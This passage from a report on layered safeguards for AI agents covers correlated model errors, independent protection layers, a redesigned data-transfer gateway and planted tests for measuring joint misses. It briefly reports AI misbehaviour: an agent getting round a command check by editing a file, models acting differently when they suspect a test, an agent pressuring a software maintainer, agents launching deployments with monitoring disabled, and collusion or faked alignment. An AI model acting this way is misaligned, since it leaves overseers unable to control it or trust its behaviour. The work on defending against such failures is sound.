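If people add little to an automated check, a company might add more automated checks instead. How much this helps depends on whether language models make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They would have matched a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

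The 60% figure is how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. It doesn't measure how often both were wrong, so a company can't use it as a joint miss rate in a fault tree. In an approval, the only wrong answer to a harmful request is to approve it, so two models that both miss the harm always agree. The figure is still evidence that models share misconceptions.

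Kim and colleagues also used one model to mark the answers of others. It scored less accurate models too highly because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, and the effect was especially strong for models from the same company. An agent and its checker often come from the same company too. If the agent picks the wrong contractor because of a misconception they share, the checker may accept the choice.

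In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models are, adjusting for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance, giving 0 for independent models and 1 for complete agreement. More capable models made more similar mistakes by this measure. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

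For yes-or-no decisions, the measure depends only on how often two checkers are both right or both wrong. In Anthropic's joint table, the testers caught only 5% of what the classifier missed, yet the measure is about 0.02, which looks like near-independence. The measure describes how alike two checkers are overall, and they can be very different simply because one is much worse.

Beaumaster and Schrater (October 2026) measured joint errors directly, though in a card game. Hanabi players give one another hints, and in this version each player followed one of two hidden conventions for interpreting them. Models read a transcript of the opening rounds and had to infer each player's convention. The researchers measured how often three readers of the same transcript were all wrong about a player. They counted only players who had already received a hint, so that the readers had some evidence.

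| Three readers | Average error rate | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent | Equivalent number of independent readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 32.4% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 1.31 |
| Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.5% | 9.0% | 0.15% | 1.11 |
| Three different Claude models | 17.4% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 1.48 |

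The last column is the number of independent readers, each with the same average error rate, who would all be wrong as often as the three copies were. It equals the logarithm of the joint error rate divided by the logarithm of the average error rate. For Opus 5.5, three copies were equivalent to only 1.11 independent readers. From GPT-5.4-mini to Opus 5.5, the average error rate fell by almost two thirds, but the rate at which all three copies were wrong fell by less than half.

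The difficulty theory explains this. A weaker model makes many errors on cases where it is unsure, and another copy may guess those correctly. A stronger model gets most of those cases right, so its remaining errors are mainly ones that every copy makes. When one copy of GPT-5.4-mini misread a player, three other copies all made the same error 41% of the time, compared with 78% for Opus 5.5. Running Opus 5.5 at maximum reasoning effort used 13 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) but did not make the copies any more independent.

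These numbers shouldn't be used directly to estimate failures in approvals, because inferring a convention in a card game is a different task from judging a dangerous command. But they show that repeating a check could add little protection. If three copies of a classifier that misses 11% of dangerous commands were also equivalent to 1.11 independent ones, together they would miss about 8.6%, compared with about 0.1% for three fully independent copies.

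Mixing models helped more. The three different Claude models were less accurate on average than Opus 5.5, but all three were wrong at the same time less often than three copies of Opus 5.5 were. They still failed together far more often than independent readers would, because some players were hard for all of them to read.

Even identical copies can fail separately if they don't receive identical inputs. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. The second copy kept working in 82% of the failures caused by software faults, because the two machines were rarely in exactly the same state. In a separate experiment, researchers slightly altered inputs that had made Knight and Leveson's programs fail, then ran the programs again. The chance of another failure ranged from zero to 99%, depending on the fault.

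## What do separate controls look like, and when are they better than one approval?

Separate controls check for different harms, or for the same harm using different information. If two controls check for the same harm and each misses 10% of cases, together they might miss about 2%, compared with 10% for one approval. But separate controls also block more acceptable actions, cost more to run and can slow the work down, so they make most sense for actions that could do serious damage and are hard to undo.

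### The customer file, redesigned

The agent still needs to send customer records to the contractor who prints the letters, but the employee's click is no longer the only control.

The company starts by closing the other routes. The agent could upload files to a shared folder without asking anyone, so a control on emails alone would achieve little. In the new design, the agent can't send anything outside the company directly. It can only queue a file, and a separate program, the gateway, sends the file once every control has allowed it.

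For security, the company runs the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where a program can reach only listed files and network addresses. The gateway sends files only to addresses in the company's contractor register, which only the purchasing staff can edit. A planted instruction might still make the agent request a transfer to an attacker, but a convincing explanation no longer helps the attacker, because the gateway doesn't use it.

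For the legal check, the legal team lists the types of data each contractor may receive, the purpose, and the countries where the contractor may store the data. The printer, for example, may receive names and postal addresses. A program compares the file's columns with that list and blocks the file if it contains bank details, so the employee no longer has to remember the contract. However, if the lawyer who wrote the list misread the contract, the program will repeat the mistake on every transfer to that contractor.

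To catch ordinary mistakes, automated tests check that the number of rows matches the mailing list and that the contractor matches the purchase order. The company also keeps the transfer reversible for as long as it can. The gateway sends an encrypted file at once but holds back the key for an hour, so anyone who notices a mistake in that time can cancel. The delay only gives other controls time to find errors. Citigroup could reverse its $81 trillion credit because an employee noticed it before any money had left the bank.

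The employee then decides the questions that no written rule covers, such as whether there is a good reason for the mailing and whether it should go to customers who have just closed their accounts. The gateway shows the employee the user's original instruction, the contractor's entry in the register and a sample of the rows, so the employee doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of them. Routine mailings to a familiar contractor might go out without the employee's review, which would leave more time for unusual ones.

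| Control | Attack | Unlawful transfer | Wrong file or recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox and address rule | Stops transfers to unknown addresses | Stops transfers to companies with no contract | Stops recipients outside the register |
| Data-type check | Stops theft of data the contractor may not have | Stops forbidden types of data | Stops the full customer database |
| Automated tests and delayed key | Stops transfers that don't match the order | Little effect | Stops most mismatched files |
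| Employee | May notice an odd purpose | May notice an unusual legal problem | May notice a strange sample |

### What sandboxes and fixed rules miss

A fixed rule stops almost every case it covers, unless the software is faulty, and almost none of the others. The gateway will refuse every transfer to an unknown address, but it will allow every transfer to the printer's own account, even if an attacker has broken into that account. An average miss rate of 0.1 for this rule would mean only that one attack in ten uses a route the rule doesn't cover. Attackers who learn the rule will use those routes more often, so the miss rate will rise even though the rule hasn't changed.

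Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, among others, described a stricter design called CaMeL in 2025. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads untrusted emails and web pages but can't use any tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks fixed rules before each action. An instruction planted in an email therefore can't add a step to the plan, but it can still distort what the agent passes on, such as a summary of that email. In tests, agents using CaMeL completed fewer tasks than undefended agents.

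Written rules greatly improved the automated permission checks that Yang and colleagues tested, although a language model still had to interpret the rules. Ordinary software would apply them more consistently, but only if it could test their conditions. For example, software can compare two addresses, but it can't apply "delete only your own files" unless something records who owns each file.

A rule can also cover the wrong thing. In the test by Ji and colleagues, the agent often got round a check on commands by editing a file instead. A sandbox that limits what can change, or what can leave the company, would be harder to get round than one that forbids particular commands.

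None of these results gives a miss rate that a company could use for its own sandbox, because the rate depends on which routes that sandbox leaves open. The company has to look for those routes itself.

### Does a control count as a separate layer?

The process industry, which includes chemical plants and refineries, has tests for whether a protection counts as a separate layer. *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces a draft annex to IEC 61511, the industry's standard for automatic safety systems. According to the annex, an independent protection layer must reduce the risk at least tenfold, which means a miss rate of 0.1 or lower. It must also be specific, independent, dependable and auditable.

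| Test | What it requires | Original approval | Gateway's address rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specific | Its purpose is to prevent one hazardous event | Fails, because it has three safety functions | Passes for transfers to unknown addresses |
| Independent | It doesn't rely on the other layers | Fails if the company counts it as three layers | Passes if no other control uses the register |
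| Dependable | It can be relied on to work, and its design allows for both random and built-in faults | Doubtful, because tiredness or a false explanation can defeat it | Passes if the register is correct |
| Auditable | Staff can test it regularly | Passes only if the company runs seeded tests for all three harms | Passes, because staff can try sending harmless files to forbidden addresses |

In practice, analysts judge each accident scenario separately, although a strict reading of "specific" would rule out most of the controls in the redesign because they can stop more than one harm. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, notes that the same safeguard may be an independent layer in one scenario but not in another. The address rule could therefore count as an independent layer against an attacker with an unknown address, but not against one who controls the printer's account.

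Two protection layers are independent only if no single failure can disable both, according to Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*. They treat a layer as including everything it needs to work, down to the valves and small pipes that connect a sensor. For an approval step, that would include the screen, the login system and the source of every fact displayed.

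They also give no credit to an operator for catching a problem that the same operator caused, because the tiredness, distraction or bad instructions behind the first error may still be present. Suppose the employee typed the wrong contractor's name when giving the agent its task. The agent follows the instruction and asks for approval. The employee still has the wrong name in mind, so the approval offers little protection.

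A worked example in the draft annex shows how a control can count as protection in one scenario but not in another. A chemical reactor loses its cooling water about once in ten years, which could lead to a fire. Four protections with miss rates of 0.1 and a relief valve with a miss rate of 0.01 reduce the estimated frequency of a fire to once in ten million years. One of the four is a control loop that shuts off the steam heating the reactor. If a fault in that control loop starts the trouble instead, the analysts can't count it as protection, and the estimate rises to once in a million years. The operator's response to an alarm counts separately only because the alarm runs on a different controller.

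Similarly, if a company's agent runs the data-type check itself, the company should not count that check as protection against an attack that has taken over the agent.

### How much credit can a person have?

When safety engineers rely on a human action, they usually assume a miss rate of at least 0.1. HSE's guidance on control systems gives 0.1 as typical for a well-designed system, and says 0.01 may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and with regular monitoring. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats an alarm and the operator's response as reducing risk by a factor of up to ten. A company that claims a larger reduction must meet the stricter standard for automatic safety systems.

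The annex that Frederickson reproduces gives similar typical values: 0.1 for an operator responding to an alarm, 0.01 for a trained person who is not under stress, and between 0.5 and 1 for a person under stress.

Bridges and colleagues accept 0.1 without further calculation only if four conditions hold:

- The operator has at least 15 minutes to notice the problem, work out the cause and act.
- The operator has explicit criteria and instructions for responding.
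- The response doesn't need several people.
- The operator can tell whether the response is working.

The employee at the original approval step has no written criteria for refusing. They also can't tell whether a refusal worked, because the agent can still upload the file to the shared folder. The employee could spend 15 minutes on a request, but few people would.

A bigger difference is that a plant operator responds to an alarm, while an employee approving requests has to notice the problem unprompted, and harmful requests look much like acceptable ones. A miss rate of 0.1 is therefore optimistic for an approval step. Even with the best screen, the volunteers tested by Hossain and colleagues missed more than twice that share of bad requests, so they wouldn't meet the tenfold minimum.

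Bridges and colleagues ask a plant to validate the figure with drill records or by another method. They also ask it to audit the process after a year and then typically every five years. Seeded tests could serve as the drills for an approval step. Five years between audits would be far too long for an agent whose model changes every few months.

### One control per harm isn't enough

Suppose the company replaces the employee with a separate specialist control for each harm. Each harm still has to get past only one barrier. With miss rates of 0.1, the controls still let through one in ten attacks, one in ten unlawful transfers and one in ten wrong files.

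On an afternoon with one request of each kind, separate controls make it much less likely that all three get through, but the average number that get through is still 0.3. To lower that average, the company needs a second control for each harm.

Suppose the company also keeps the employee, so every harm has to get past both a specialist control and the employee. If the two fail independently, each harm gets through 1% of the time, and the average number that get through falls to 0.03. The employee is still a shared event in all three fault trees, but sharing one person does much less damage when each harm has another barrier. If the employee approves everything on one afternoon in ten, the chance that all three harms get through is 0.1 × 0.1³ = 0.0001, a thousandth of what it was when the employee worked alone.

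Real controls rarely cover all the same attacks. The data-type check may stop an attack that takes bank details, but it won't stop one that takes only names and addresses, which the printer is allowed to have. Suppose the check can recognise 30% of attacks and misses a tenth of those. It then misses 73% of all attacks (70% + 3%). Combined with an independent address rule that misses 10%, it lets through 7.3%. Two independent controls that each covered every attack and missed 10% would let through 1%. A risk register that marks both controls as "covers attacks" wouldn't show this difference.

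### Comparing the designs

The next table compares how well each design stops one harmful action that all of its controls could stop. Each control misses 10% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 5% of acceptable ones. The two reviewers have THERP's "high" level of dependence for both misses and false blocks. The diverse controls have a beta factor (β) of 0.1 for misses, and their false blocks are independent. The last two columns assume 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful.

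| Design | Miss rate | Acceptable actions blocked | Harmful actions let through | Acceptable actions blocked, number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One approval | 0.1 | 5% | 1.0 | 500 |
| Two highly dependent reviewers | 0.055 | 7.4% | 0.55 | 737 |
| Two diverse controls | 0.018 | 9.8% | 0.18 | 974 |
| Three diverse controls | 0.011 | 14.3% | 0.11 | 1,425 |

Two diverse controls let through a third as many harmful actions as two similar reviewers, but that advantage depends heavily on β. If β were 0.5, the diverse controls would do hardly better than the reviewers. Controls described as diverse can still have a high β. Nobody has measured β for the controls in the redesign, and in Anthropic's experiment the classifier and the testers overlapped a good deal.

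Each extra control prevents fewer harmful actions than the one before, while false blocks increase steadily. In this example, replacing one approval with two diverse controls prevents about 0.8 more harmful actions and blocks about 475 more acceptable ones, or roughly 580 false blocks for each harmful action prevented. A third control adds about 6,100 false blocks for each further harmful action it prevents.

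If sorting out a false block takes $10 of staff time, the second control is worth having when an average harmful action would cost more than about $5,800, and the third only when it would cost more than about $61,000. These thresholds leave out the cost of building and running the controls. They also assume that one request in a thousand is harmful. If one in a hundred were, both thresholds would be about ten times lower.

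A mailing that goes out next week can wait an hour for the decryption key, but an agent that answers customers in real time would have to rely on controls that work within seconds.

### Reducing the false blocks

Voting is one way to reduce false blocks. If the gateway blocks an action only when at least two of the three diverse controls reject it, false blocks fall from 14.3% to 0.7%. The miss rate rises from 0.011 to about 0.033, still a third of the rate for one approval. On these assumptions, voting produces fewer false blocks and fewer misses than one approval.

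But voting works only when every control can detect the harm. In the redesigned system, the data-type check may be the only control that can detect an unlawful transfer, and the others could outvote it. The company would do better to let each specialist control block any transfer that fails its check, and use voting only among controls that check for the same harm.

Another way is to let a person release actions that the controls have wrongly blocked. Bridges and colleagues see this as a strength of human operators, who can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown. But wrong releases can cancel the benefit of separate controls. Suppose two diverse controls block 98.2% of harmful actions, and an employee who can release any of them wrongly releases one in ten of those. Then 1.8% of harmful actions get past the controls and the employee releases another 9.8%, so about 11.6% get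 through, which is worse than with the original approval.

An employee who knows why a control blocked something should do better than that. With wrongful releases at 1%, the total would be about 2.8%. Letting the employee release only the blocks that involve judgment is safer still. If the gateway blocks an unknown address, the employee can ask the purchasing staff to add the contractor to the register, which brings in someone with different information.

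### Finding what the controls share

Even controls that look separate may share a weakness. One way to look for it is to draw a grid with a row for each control and a column for each condition that could defeat a control. If every control fails in the same column, that condition is a common cause of failure.

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use such a grid for alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as intended. They compare seven techniques:

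- RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- RLAIF does the same with ratings from another AI model.
- Weak-to-strong generalization uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.
- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds patterns of internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty, and changes them.
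- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but not act.
- Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the results.

Here is their table, rearranged by condition:

| Condition | Techniques that it could defeat | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers won't accept the cost of the technique | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
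| AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
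| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over safely to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization appear in the same rows, so by this table, adding one to the other covers no new condition. RLHF differs from them only on collusion. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Only the last condition could clearly make both fail, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them.

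The entries are judgments, and Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. Some entries conflict with the paper's text. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but the text says the AI systems working on its subtasks may be prone to both. The table can show where two techniques might fail together, but it doesn't show how likely each condition is or how often a technique fails under it, so it can't give a joint miss rate.

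The same method exposes a flaw in the redesigned customer-file system:

| What goes wrong | Address rule | Data-type check | Automated tests | Employee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's explanation is false | Works | Works | Works | Works if the employee relies on the gateway's evidence |
| The legal team left out a restriction | Doesn't help | Fails | Doesn't help | May notice |
| The employee is tired | Works | Works | Works | Fails |
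| An attacker has tricked purchasing staff into changing the printer's address | Fails | Fails | Fails | Probably fails |
| A fault makes the gateway send files without waiting | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A false address in the register defeats all four controls. The address rule allows it, the data-type check passes because the printer may have this data, the tests pass because the contractor's name matches the order, and the evidence shown to the employee includes the false entry. The redesign also sends every transfer through one gateway, so a single software fault could bypass them all.

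The company can fix the first problem by phoning the contractor on a number it already has before changing an address. It can address the second by making the encryption key available only from a separate system that checks the approvals itself. It can also keep the mail server's old block on unknown addresses, using a list that the gateway can't edit.

If the company uses language models as controls, the grid also needs columns for faults in their training data and in any underlying model they share. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) warns that either could give two controls the same limitations. McDermid and his colleagues think a safety argument is especially prone to this kind of failure when it relies on one AI system's assessment of another.

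### The Therac-25

When a new control seems to cover everything, the old ones can look like a waste of money. The Canadian company AECL made this kind of decision when it designed the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with radiation. The earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 had hardware protections that worked without the computer, including interlocks that prevented the beam from switching on when the equipment was in an unsafe position. In the Therac-25, AECL gave many of these jobs to software and didn't duplicate all of the hardware.

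*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

The older Therac-20 had a related software fault that could blow fuses or trip breakers, but independent protective circuits kept the beam off, according to BTW Media. Those circuits are why this kind of fault was a nuisance on the Therac-20 but dangerous on the Therac-25, which lacked them. The two machines differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show how much the missing hardware added to the risk in general.

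AECL's later corrections included a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after one pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as an independent safety mechanism against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. It could stop an overdose even if no one knew which software fault had caused it.

But hardware isn't automatically independent. Leveson writes in *The Therac-25*, a thirty-year retrospective, that software often controls the hardware backups still in use. The mail server's block would have the same weakness if the gateway could update the server's list of addresses. An attacker who took over the gateway could then remove both barriers.

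### The case for one approver

Improving one control sometimes helps more than adding another. Adding a highly dependent second reviewer lowers the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.055. Halving the first reviewer's miss rate would lower it to 0.05 without paying a second reviewer. Better evidence on the screen might halve the miss rate, as it did for the volunteers Hossain and colleagues tested.

Samanta and Mitra compared two designs that would each fail once in a million times if their parts failed independently. One had two parts that each failed once in a thousand times, and the other had three that each failed once in a hundred. The two-part design failed less often whenever the dependence weight was above about 0.03. That threshold is below even the 0.05 that THERP assigns to low dependence.

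Samanta and Mitra also estimated dependence from about 110 reported errors in testing and calibration at American reactors. The weight was about 0.2 for two parts, 0.3 for three and 0.4 for four. With these estimates, adding a fourth part raised the chance of total failure from 0.0016 to 0.0021. The evidence is weak, because they had to assume the basic error rate and reuse the same records for all three sizes of system. The errors also came from operators repeating a task, so they provide little evidence about controls that work in different ways.

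A single approver can also see how the parts of an action fit together. Each specialist control examines one aspect of a transfer, so a transfer can pass every check and still be a bad idea. An agent might send the printer a few hundred names each day for three weeks, in files that are each small, lawful and correctly addressed but together contain the whole customer list. A person who follows the whole task might notice. The approver loses this advantage if the approval screen shows only the latest file, as the original one did.

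The other argument for one approver is accountability. When four controls have four owners, each owner may assume that another will catch a problem, and after an accident each can show that their control did what its specification required. With one approver, everyone knows whom to ask. But the company can use separate controls and still make one manager responsible for external transfers, with the authority to stop them and a budget for testing the controls.

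One approver, or none, may be enough for an action that is easy to undo, such as saving a draft letter in an internal folder. Sending the customer file needs more, because the company can't reliably get the records back once the contractor has opened them. Two of the three possible harms are also easy to check for with programs that use information the employee doesn't rely on. The legal check is harder to duplicate. If only one lawyer at the company understands the contract, adding a second reviewer who hasn't read it would cause false blocks and delay but stop few unlawful transfers. The company would do better to give that lawyer more time.

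## How can shared failure be measured, and where do the estimates break down?

A company can measure how often its controls fail together by planting harmless test requests and recording what every control does with each one. A few hundred tests can reveal a large overlap in what two controls miss, but they can't establish that a joint miss rate is very low, and they provide little evidence about attacks that nobody thought to plant. Where the evidence is insufficient, the company can still try a range of beta factors (β) and see whether its decision changes.

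### Building the joint table

Suppose the company wants to know how often an attack gets past both the employee and a program that inspects requests. It writes several hundred attacks, mixes them with real requests and sends each one to both controls. The employee has to judge even the planted attacks that the program blocks, so that the company can learn which of those attacks the employee would also have caught. A separate system holds back the planted files, so no data leaves the company whatever the controls decide.

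The company also needs to plant unlawful transfers and wrong files. To find out whether one lapse can disable all three functions, it can plant one request of each kind on each test afternoon and count the afternoons when the employee approves all three. The employee shouldn't learn any results until the afternoon is over, since seeing one mistake may make them more careful about the next request.

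Each planted request should have a harmless twin that differs only in the fact that makes the request harmful. For example, the same file of birth dates might go to one contractor whose contract allows it and another whose contract doesn't. The twins measure false blocks and expose a reviewer who catches attacks only by refusing anything unusual.

*SEAM* (2026), a test set for AI agents that operate websites, uses pairs of this kind. *SEAM* checked its labels by showing both versions to a language model without saying which was harmful. The model agreed with the intended label in 2,221 of 2,400 verdicts, and most of the disagreements were harmful tasks that it called safe. *SEAM* also included deliberately broken tasks to test the audit, which caught 9 of 10. A company could similarly ask a second lawyer to label its planted transfers before blaming an employee for missing one.

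The total must include tests that produce no verdict. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a report whose pass rate left out checks that failed to run. If a program misses 27 of the 270 planted attacks it judges and lets another 30 through because it times out, its miss rate is 57 out of 300, or 19%. Leaving out the timeouts would give 10%. Airport test records have also had gaps, and the US Congress's audit agency recommended that the Transportation Security Administration collect complete results from the tests of its X-ray operators (GAO, 2016).

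A count of missed harmful actions should start before the first control, because some of those actions may never reach a reviewer. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose that AI developers plant flaws across all the work their agents do and report the share that gets past both AI monitors and people. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and people review about 50 of them. A planted flaw could escape because no monitor covered it, a monitor missed it, a later filter removed the flag, or the reviewer saw nothing wrong.

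Pistillo and colleagues report that nobody has run such a test on these reviewers, or at least that nobody has shared one. Anthropic's experiment tested 1,053 people recruited from outside the company.

### From counts to estimates

Here is an invented joint table for 400 planted attacks:

| | Program blocked | Program missed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Employee refused** | 332 | 28 | 360 |
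| **Employee approved** | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| **Total** | 360 | 40 | 400 |

Each control misses 10% of the attacks. The company can calculate the following from the table:

| Estimate | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint miss rate | 12 ÷ 400 | 0.03 |
| Employee's miss rate when the program has missed | 12 ÷ 40 | 0.30 |
| Joint misses expected if independent | 400 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 4 |
| Ratio of observed to expected joint misses | 12 ÷ 4 | 3 |
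| β | Solve 0.1β + (0.1 × (1 − β))² = 0.03 | 0.24 |
| α₂ | 12 ÷ (28 + 28 + 12) | 0.18 |

The second line, the conditional miss rate, is the most useful figure for deciding whether to keep the employee as a second control. The employee misses 30% of the attacks that get past the program, compared with 10% of all attacks.

β is lower than 0.30 because it leaves out coincidental joint misses, while the alpha factor α₂ counts all 12 joint misses as shared failures.

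The ratio is easy to misread when miss rates are high. In Anthropic's experiment it was only about 1.1, but the testers missed so many commands that it couldn't have exceeded 1.16. A company comparing several pairs of controls should therefore report the conditional miss rate alongside the ratio.

### How many tests are enough?

Even 400 tests leave a lot of uncertainty, because only 40 of them show how the employee performs on attacks the program misses. A 95% interval for the conditional miss rate runs from about 17% to 47%. If each control's own miss rate is 0.1, β could be between about 0.08 and 0.43. A better program would leave even less data, because one that missed 1% of attacks would produce only about four misses in 400 tests.

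If the company runs 300 tests and finds no joint misses, it can say with 95% confidence that the true joint miss rate is below about 1%, but not that it is much lower. If the rate were 1%, the chance of finding no joint misses would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. When there are no joint misses, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives the approximate upper limit on the rate. Supporting a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a joint miss, and a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000. A single joint miss raises the number of tests needed to support a rate below 1% from about 300 to about 470.

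These figures assume 300 different attacks. If the company writes 30 attacks and makes ten slight variations of each, the controls may treat all ten alike. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of variations and ρ is the correlation between results within a set. With k = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 tests provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, and finding no joint misses would support only an upper limit of about 5% on the joint miss rate.

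Testing people also takes a long time. An employee who handles 40 requests a day sees 200 in a working week. At two planted attacks a week, 300 tests would take nearly three years. At ten a week, they would take 30 weeks, but one request in 20 would be a test, while perhaps only one real request in a thousand is harmful.

### Reviewers behave differently under test

For years, airports have tested baggage screeners with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that airports use it to make targets less rare, to give screeners feedback and to measure their performance. The first two uses should improve detection, so a miss rate measured this way applies to screeners who face regular tests, and screeners may miss more if the tests stop.

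Frequent tests may also increase false blocks. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people raise more false alarms when targets are common. The company can check this by comparing false blocks of real requests in weeks with many tests and weeks with few.

Planted tests may not replace a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials (extra cases that contain a target) did not improve detection compared with double screening.

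People may also know they are being tested. Forensic laboratories usually tell analysts when they are taking a proficiency test, and *Blind testing in firearms* warns that this may inflate accuracy, partly because analysts behave differently than in routine work. The Houston Forensic Science Center tries to avoid the problem by disguising test samples as real cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the centre first studied how real evidence reached each section, from toxicology to fingerprints, so that its tests could follow the same route.

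A planted customer file should also come through the agent, have an ordinary file name and arrive at an ordinary time. Tests of automated controls need the same disguise, since AI models can also behave differently when they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that planted tests plausibly overstate how well controls detect real problems. The tests could also understate it if the company writes attacks that are harder to spot than real ones.

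The company should record when each test happens and how busy the employee is. Suppose two reviewers work independently at any given level of workload. Each misses 4% of attacks during quiet periods, which make up three quarters of the tests, and 28% during busy ones:

| Period | Each reviewer's miss rate | Joint miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet | 4% | 0.16% |
| Busy | 28% | 7.8% |
| All tests | 10% | 2.1% |

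Across all tests, the joint miss rate is twice what the company would expect from two independent reviewers who each miss 10%. Workload is the coupling factor, so giving the reviewers more support in busy periods would help more than choosing reviewers with different training. If the company tested only in quiet periods, it would underestimate the overall joint miss rate by a factor of 13.

Splitting the results makes each sample smaller. If 300 tests are divided equally among four periods, each period has 75, and finding no joint misses in 75 tests supports only the conclusion that the joint-miss rate is below about 4%.

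### Old records and changing models

American nuclear analysts base their estimates on 15 years of failure records and update them every five years, according to Ma and colleagues. Even so, they sometimes have too few failures to make the estimates they need. NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* counts 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, of which only 10 affected similar equipment in more than one reactor at the same site.

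Analysts had been using figures from single reactors for these cases, which probably exaggerated the risk. Until better estimates are available, the NRC tells analysts to multiply the shared-failure figures by 0.1. For a group of four emergency generators spread across two reactors, this lowers the estimated chance of a shared cause stopping all four, from about 46 to about 4.6 in a million. The NRC bases the factor on judgment as well as the records. It advises analysts to treat the factor as a key uncertainty and to calculate how much the result could change.

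Approval steps have much shorter records, and the systems change much faster. Suppose the agent's supplier replaces its model every month. At ten planted attacks a week, the company would complete about 40 tests before each change. If none of those tests produced a joint miss, the results would support only the claim that the joint-miss rate is below about 7%. Combining results from six models would give a larger sample, but the average might not describe the next model.

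Whenever the company updates the program that inspects requests, it can run all the old planted attacks through the new version and compare the results with the employees' recorded decisions. This updates the joint table overnight without asking employees to judge the same requests again. It works only if the employees decided without seeing the old program's verdicts. It also doesn't help when a new agent writes more persuasive explanations, because the employees were responding to the old agent's explanations.

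Some failures will be missing from any set of tests. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers build agents to work across many situations, so nobody can list every sequence of actions and every failure in advance. They add that testing tasks with many steps costs far more than testing single answers, and that most companies that deploy agents can't afford reliable coverage. A planted set therefore measures β only for the failures its designers thought of, and they may have missed the same shared cause when they designed the controls.

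### Attackers look for the shared weakness

An average miss rate can understate the risk because an attacker can choose which request to send. Suppose the company plants equal numbers of five types of attack and measures joint miss rates of 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.3% and 12%, which average 3%. An attacker who discovers the fifth type will use it every time and succeed 12% of the time. If each attempt is independent and nobody reacts to the failures, 20 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success.

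An attacker can also target the reviewer. Ditz and colleagues treat human oversight as an IT system and apply STRIDE, a standard list of six kinds of security threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They note that bribery, coercion and disgruntled employees matter especially for human oversight, though cybersecurity researchers seldom study them.

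A company could use the list to plan its tests. For spoofing, it might plant a request with a forged note from the finance director. For denial of service, it might hide an attack among 200 harmless requests.

In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and pressured its maintainer. An agent can also avoid its controls altogether. Pistillo and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that its agents had launched deployments with monitoring disabled. A test of how well the monitor judges requests would miss this kind of failure, because the monitor never receives the request.

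Past frequencies probably understate the risk from anyone who can learn from failed attempts. To account for this, the company can give a team of testers the earlier results and a fixed number of attempts, then report the joint miss rate for the team's best attack as well as the average. The best-attack rate is still only a lower limit on what a more skilled attacker could achieve.

### Accidents in which every control works

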